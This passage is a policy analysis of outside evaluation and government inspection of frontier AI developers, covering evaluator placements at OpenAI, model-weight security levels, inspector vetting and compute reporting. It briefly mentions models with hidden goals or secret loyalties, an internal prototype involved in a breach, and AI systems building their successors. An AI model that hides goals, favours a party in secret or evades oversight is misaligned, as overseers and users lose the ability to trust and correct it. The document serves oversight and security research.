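| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages all staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
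| Nearest stage | Monitoring | Periodic audit |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact information simply because it was unfavourable. But an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company withheld a document to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that redacting the evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

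Apollo is also under an unusual restriction: it can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip, but it gives OpenAI a say over testimony that may be critical of the company. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo regards the pilot as a first step towards broader rights. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* adds that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee has. For example, someone who wants to know whether a developer trained a model to pass a particular safety test has to see the training data.

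METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does, though over a smaller area. It will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. It will therefore monitor one part of the company much as an inspector would, then write up the results as an audit. OpenAI and METR had also agreed in outline on another test of the monitoring system, but were still discussing its scope.

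Transluce will audit OpenAI's safety tests for gaps in what the company checks after training. It also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The study could be useful because good tests make little difference if managers overlook the results.

Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI find and correct problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The work may well make models safer, but it does not fit any of the four stages because Goodfire's main job is to help the company rather than judge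 it.

Both companies hosted one-off reviews before a standing team, the reverse of how a new regulator would normally proceed. This is probably because a review with a fixed subject and end date requires less commitment from the host. A company can agree to answer seven questions in six days without deciding whether to accept outsiders in its offices all year.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

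In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that evaluators learn what they have missed by talking to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

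OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise itself, because an employee can ask almost any colleague a question without the company's permission and Apollo cannot. Mowshowitz agrees, but says OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing good assessors and giving them worthwhile tasks. He also noticed that the announcement linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. That suits OpenAI, because the accord's commitment is looser and the programme's terms come closer to meeting it.

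By mid-November the placements had produced few public results. Apollo plans to publish one report on what training encourages and another on tests, internal use and detection. Boise State Public Radio credits outside evaluators with drawing attention to risks, and mentions a recent report about Anthropic using AI to considerably speed up model development. The report had made some people in the field more worried about AI systems that build their own successors.

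### Private evaluators or government officials

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued before the November elections that the US government should rely on private evaluators instead of sending its own staff. He wants evaluators to investigate incidents and to monitor each company continuously by reading its Slack messages and logs and questioning its executives. They would communicate directly with officials, who would decide what to do.

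Leicht gives four reasons for using outside evaluators rather than government staff. First, the government lacks people with the necessary skills, whereas evaluators already have some and can hire more quickly. Second, several agencies want to control AI policy, and expertise built up in one may be wasted if another wins, while a private organisation could work for whichever agency won. Third, evaluators already know the people at AI companies and how they talk. Leicht expects that if officials from the National Security Agency joined a safety team's Slack channel, "the channel would go quiet". Fourth, he thinks putting government staff inside private companies, as China does, would be too intrusive, and he sees evaluators as a layer of separation between the government and the companies.

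The shortage of skilled officials is a strong reason to use private evaluators for now, but the shortage would last longer if the government never hired any. Leicht accepts that officials would need some expertise to oversee the evaluators. He also acknowledges a drawback of familiarity, which is that evaluators who get on well with a company may find it harder to criticise. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff might say less on Slack to METR, as they might to officials. The worry about government intrusion is a more lasting reason to use private evaluators, because they cannot order a company to do anything, and officials would have to decide separately whether to act on their findings.

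Apollo Research makes a different case for outside evaluators, one that does not depend on the state of the government. An evaluator can study a developer's secrets and publish only its conclusion, which gives the public some assurance without revealing anything to competitors. It can also use the same experts at several companies, though Apollo says this works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry. Government supervisors could do both as well, as bank examiners have for decades.

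The main objection to relying on private evaluators is that companies can stop inviting them. Leicht agrees that voluntary access "is no system of governance". The possibility of losing access affects an evaluator long before any company withdraws it. By its own account, METR offered companies the chance to withdraw from one review without public notice and drafted another with future invitations in mind. Companies also choose their evaluators, so they might replace one that became too critical with a gentler competitor while still allowing outside evaluation.

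Leicht argued that the government should demand the access, because evaluators with official backing would have less need to be friendly. He preferred a law, and the FRONTIER Act would make access a legal duty for the largest developers. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, so he proposed that the White House simply tell companies what it wanted, by telephone if necessary. He expected them to comply to avoid a fight with the administration, although he admitted that this approach was "not precisely constitutional".

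A call from the White House might get evaluators inside a developer faster than a bill would. But it would not give them a right they could enforce in court, and their access would depend on both the administration's continued interest and the company's goodwill. If a developer let an agreement lapse after a critical report, the evaluators would have to leave, and the White House would have to decide whether to call again.

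## Model weights and computing clusters as key assets

When a developer ends a voluntary agreement, the evaluators leave, but the company keeps its model weights and the computing cluster that produced them. Governments already base their monitoring of some firms on what those firms hold, such as plutonium or defence secrets, and the IAEA's cap on inspection at a plant rises with the amount of plutonium there.

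The argument for treating AI developers the same way starts with how little a thief would have to spend to use a stolen model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, and the cost of running such a model at under half a cent for about every 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could also remove the safeguards and pass the model on.

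Nobody can copy a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, and few companies can afford to build one. The main danger is that someone will use one to train a dangerous model or run a stolen one without being noticed. A regulator therefore needs to know who can access the weights and what the cluster is being used for.

### Why oversight at release comes late

Model weights are worth stealing even before a developer releases the model. They gain value as training proceeds, and the company often uses the finished model internally before customers see it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and may have permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. The OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach was at this internal stage.

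Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act, two state laws and a federal bill from 2025, and found gaps in all of them. The federal bill let regulators demand code and even weights, but it had no means of enforcement unless a company released its system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover internal use, through quarterly summaries from developers. But a company can retrain an internal model every week, and neither law defines which changes would require an earlier update.

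Regulators also have few ways to check those summaries. Customers, journalists and academics test public models and complain about their faults, but outsiders may not know that an internal model exists.

Some of these gaps may be matters of interpretation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) looked at how existing rules use the word "deploy" and concluded that most of them could cover internal use. A regulator could act on that reading without a new law, though a developer would probably contest it. The regulator would also have to decide what to ask for, since this is not specified in the rules discussed in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

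### RAND's security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a developer's defences could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres and outside security reviews |
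| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Fewer people with access, who reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, and supervision of everyone who enters |

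A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a limit on outgoing data can make stealing them very slow. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware allows out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief using the full allowance would need 200 days. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would do little good and badly disrupt legitimate work.

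RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND offered the levels as guidance rather than a legal standard, so an inspector could not cite a company for missing an SL4 measure unless a regulator had first made that measure a rule.

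OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below SL3 in December 2026, according to a Financial Times article summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The summary leaves out who made the assessments and how. But Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and said that no other leading developer's could either.

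RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for it, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The requirements are meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in "enclaves", isolated systems inside a network with no outside connection.

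The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff vetting because companies need years to prepare these. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If a regulator didn't inspect a building until a dangerous model existed, it might have to ask the company to build another one.

### What an inspector would check

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and defence contractors. They then sketched four ways to improve security at AI developers:

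| Model | Who takes part | Who checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer above a risk threshold | Government inspectors | Large fines and suspension of training or release |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Private assessors | Loss of authorisation |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Private auditors | Public loss of certification |
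| Voluntary collaboration | Developers that volunteer | No formal checks | None |

Mitch and colleagues expect the first regulatory model to bring the most security and the heaviest burden. A developer that trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations would be in its strictest tier and would have to write a security plan. To check the plan against practice, inspectors would visit the site, interview security staff, developers and executives, and have employees walk them through tasks such as responding to a break-in.

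If the plan requires two people to approve any transfer of model weights, an inspector could pick ten transfers from the logs, check each for both approvals, and then ask an engineer to attempt a transfer alone. The last step matters most, because a company's forms can be perfect even if its system lets one person transfer weights alone. The FAA made the mistake of relying too heavily on paperwork at Boeing.

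Government hackers would also try to break in. They can imitate foreign spies more closely than most private testers because some of them have classified intelligence on how those spies work. They can also take their time, as one federal team did when it spent eight months testing a single civilian agency.

Between inspections, the company would report serious security incidents within 72 hours and lesser ones every quarter. After a failed inspection, it might have 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days for a moderate one, with monthly calls to check progress. The largest companies the New York Fed supervises took far longer, on average, to correct the problems it found. The faster timetable suits model weights because a thief needs to steal them only once. But Mitch and colleagues also found that most regimes use their penalties sparingly, and a 30-day deadline will have little effect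 if a developer expects the regulator to extend it.

### Inspectors as a route for theft

A spy could bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone with access to the weights, including inspectors. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people a company could safely trust with access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

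A developer might cut the number of people with access to these assets to 30. If the government then gave the same access to 22 supervisors, the average size of a New York Fed team in 2014 including its specialists, a spy would have almost three-quarters more people to target.

Most supervisors would not need access to the weights, since they could read incident logs and interview staff without it. But developers also have secret methods for improving their models, which are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A visitor might pick these up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An evaluator who works with several developers is a particularly attractive target, because a spy who recruited that person could learn every developer's methods.

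The simplest precaution is to make inspectors work on the company's premises, using its computers, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. This reduces inspectors' privacy, because a company that owns the computer can record which files an inspector opens and may learn what the inspector suspects before any interview. A private office like the one NRC resident inspectors have does not help if the company can monitor the computer.

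A ban on taking copies would prevent inspectors from losing the weights in transit, but it would also prevent their colleagues at headquarters from checking the evidence. Such outside review is one of the main protections against capture. The company could keep the evidence in a sealed room that only the regulator's staff may open, but this works only if the regulator trusts the seal. A ban on copies also would not protect methods that inspectors remember.

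Better hardware might reduce inspectors' need for access to model weights. *AI Security Priorities* describes devices that would hold the weights securely and could help a developer prove who had used them and where. An inspector could then check the device's records instead. Someone independent would still have to examine the device, and developers cannot yet buy one that meets the SL5 requirements.

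The third precaution is to vet the inspectors. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with the top level required for anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort. Even they would have to work in pairs. The vetting is modeled on a government clearance but done privately, and the company's own security chief would approve the building. If the company also vetted government inspectors, it could turn away a strict one on security grounds. The NRC avoided this in 1979 by refusing to let nuclear companies read its inspectors' security files.

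Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. Government clearances would be more thorough and would take the decision away from the company, but they would leave fewer people to choose from, as they do at plants that make naval fuel. The academic or non-profit researchers most willing to criticise developers might wait months for a clearance or never get one.

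The pairing rule also has a drawback: if an inspector's partner is a company employee, nobody will confide in the inspector. Pairing two inspectors would avoid this but double the staff needed for each visit. That seems justified in the few rooms where people can reach the weights. Elsewhere, the regulator could rely on ordinary vetting and let inspectors walk around alone.

### What computing providers could report

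Developers often rent computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A regulator can learn something about a training run from these providers without sending anyone to the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers help secure the models, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers tell the government, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to combat money laundering.

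A provider knows from its bills how many chips a customer used and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 96 days. In practice, the chips might spend 40% of their capacity on useful work. The total would be:

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 96 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. This run would just reach the threshold for the strictest tier that Mitch and colleagues propose. If the chips worked at only 20% of capacity, the total would be half as large. A bill alone therefore cannot settle a close case, but the regulator can use it to decide which customers to ask.

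Heim and colleagues think providers could also distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model from basic technical data. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot currently tell what the customer trained the model on or whether it ran a particular safety test. The regulator would use the providers' reports to decide where to send someone to investigate.

A 2023 executive order by President Biden led the Commerce Department to begin drafting rules that would require American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a broader duty, under which American companies would notify the government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large jobs that foreign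 customers run on their machines, and the government would halt any undeclared training run.

This would help with the problem Kwon and Casper identified, that regulators have to know which company to investigate before they can use their powers. But several leading developers own their data centres, so Google, for instance, would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues want the duty to cover such companies too. A regulator would then need a check that did not depend on the company, such as a visit to count the chips. Customers could also divide a run among several providers or move it abroad, and the proposal would do little about that unless other countries joined in.

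### The state as regulator and customer

The government that would inspect AI developers also buys from them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that this gives the executive branch a conflict of interest. The essay is about models secretly trained to favour a particular person or group. Federal agencies have strong reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president or their own officials.

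Officials would not have to ask for such a model, because a company might try to guess what they would like. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four developers worth up to $200 million each, and the executive branch also controls export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. The think tank therefore wants Congress to assign testing to GAO, which answers to Congress, or to a new body outside the president's control.

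The essay gives no example of a model with a secret loyalty to the government, so its argument depends on incentives. But the government does have leverage. According to Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became A National Security Liability*, access to one of the two models remained tied to selected or approved cybersecurity work even after the administration lifted the export controls it had imposed on Anthropic in June 2026.

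Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, has likewise said that developers should "be required to do a lot more". Only the executive branch has the intelligence agencies that know who is trying to steal model weights, and GAO could not easily replace them.

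Both arguments can be right, because protecting weights from spies and testing whom a model favours are separate jobs. The United States already divides similar work in the nuclear field. The NRC inspects the plants that make the navy's reactor fuel, and an outside board advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites. An executive agency could inspect security at AI developers while a body under Congress tested the models and published what it could.

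Congress uses these models too, but it does not license chip exports or bring antitrust cases, so its evaluators would have less power to pressure a company. The bigger difficulty is that a second set of evaluators would need the access that security inspectors are trying to restrict. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment in which researchers hid a goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors who had the weights and training data found it, but those who could only question the model did not. The second set of evaluators could use the same secure room under the same rules, but more people would still enter it.

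Under the second model that Mitch and colleagues sketch, a developer that failed its assessment would lose federal business. Defence contractors already work under a similar threat. This model would give the government some power without a new law, but only over companies that want federal contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation worries about companies' incentive to please officials, and this model would strengthen that incentive.

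### A hypothetical developer

The following example uses a fictional company, Calder. No law prescribes this sequence of steps, but each step is based on a real rule, usually one from another industry.

Calder begins with small models whose theft would hurt mainly its owners. Liaison starts in its first year, when it meets officials to learn what the law requires, as a new airline does in the FAA's preapplication phase. As Calder grows, the regulator assigns one full-time official to monitor it, as the OCC does for a midsize bank. Periodic audits start a year or two later, once the official knows the company well enough to judge it, and follow the 12-month cycle of American bank examinations. The regulator conducts an ad hoc audit only if something goes wrong, under criteria like those the NRC uses to decide whether to send a special inspection.

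Now suppose that in its second year, before it has even reached the monitoring stage, Calder decides to build a cluster for a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The sequence changes:

| Time | What happens | Stage | Rule it borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months before training | Calder tells the regulator about the data centre and sends its plans | Liaison | The IAEA's model agreement, under which a country reports a new nuclear plant once it decides to build |
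| 2 months before training | Inspectors test the building, network and staff vetting against a written standard, and Calder cannot start until it passes | First audit | The NRC's checks before a plant loads fuel |
| Training begins | Two government officers with clearances get desks and the same access as employees, except to the weights | Monitoring | The NRC's access rule, § 50.70, which also covers plants with weapons-usable uranium |
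| Month 5 | Calder wants its new model to help write the next one, so it gives notice and waits for any objection | Monitoring | Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act, for important clearing houses |
| Month 7 | Calder finds an unexplained transfer out of the enclave and reports it within 72 hours | Trigger for an ad hoc audit | The incident deadline in New York's RAISE Act |
| The same week | A team that has never inspected Calder arrives, and also examines what the two officers missed | Ad hoc audit | The NRC's incident investigation teams |
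| Month 10 | Calder releases the model | No new stage | None |
| Month 12 | Inspectors examine the whole company | Periodic audit | The annual examination of banks |

Calder goes through all four stages before its first customer uses the model. Liaison still comes first, but it now starts with the decision to build. The first audit now comes before monitoring, which begins when training does.

The officers can audit Calder's security early because the standard for it does not depend on knowing the company. Thiergart and colleagues base their rules on those that governments have long had for buildings that hold secrets. An inspector can check a door or a network cable in a company that has never trained a large model. No comparable standard exists for the model's behaviour, so an audit of Calder's safety testing would have to wait until the officers had learned how the company works.

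The early audit also puts pressure on inspectors to be lenient. If they find a serious fault two months before training, an expensive cluster may sit idle while Calder fixes it, and the company will complain to anyone who might overrule them. Visits during construction would catch some faults while they were still cheap to fix, which is one reason the NRC inspects reactors as companies build them. At Calder, these visits would have to start almost two years before training, so the regulator would need to hire and clear inspectors before it knew whether the model would be worth stealing.
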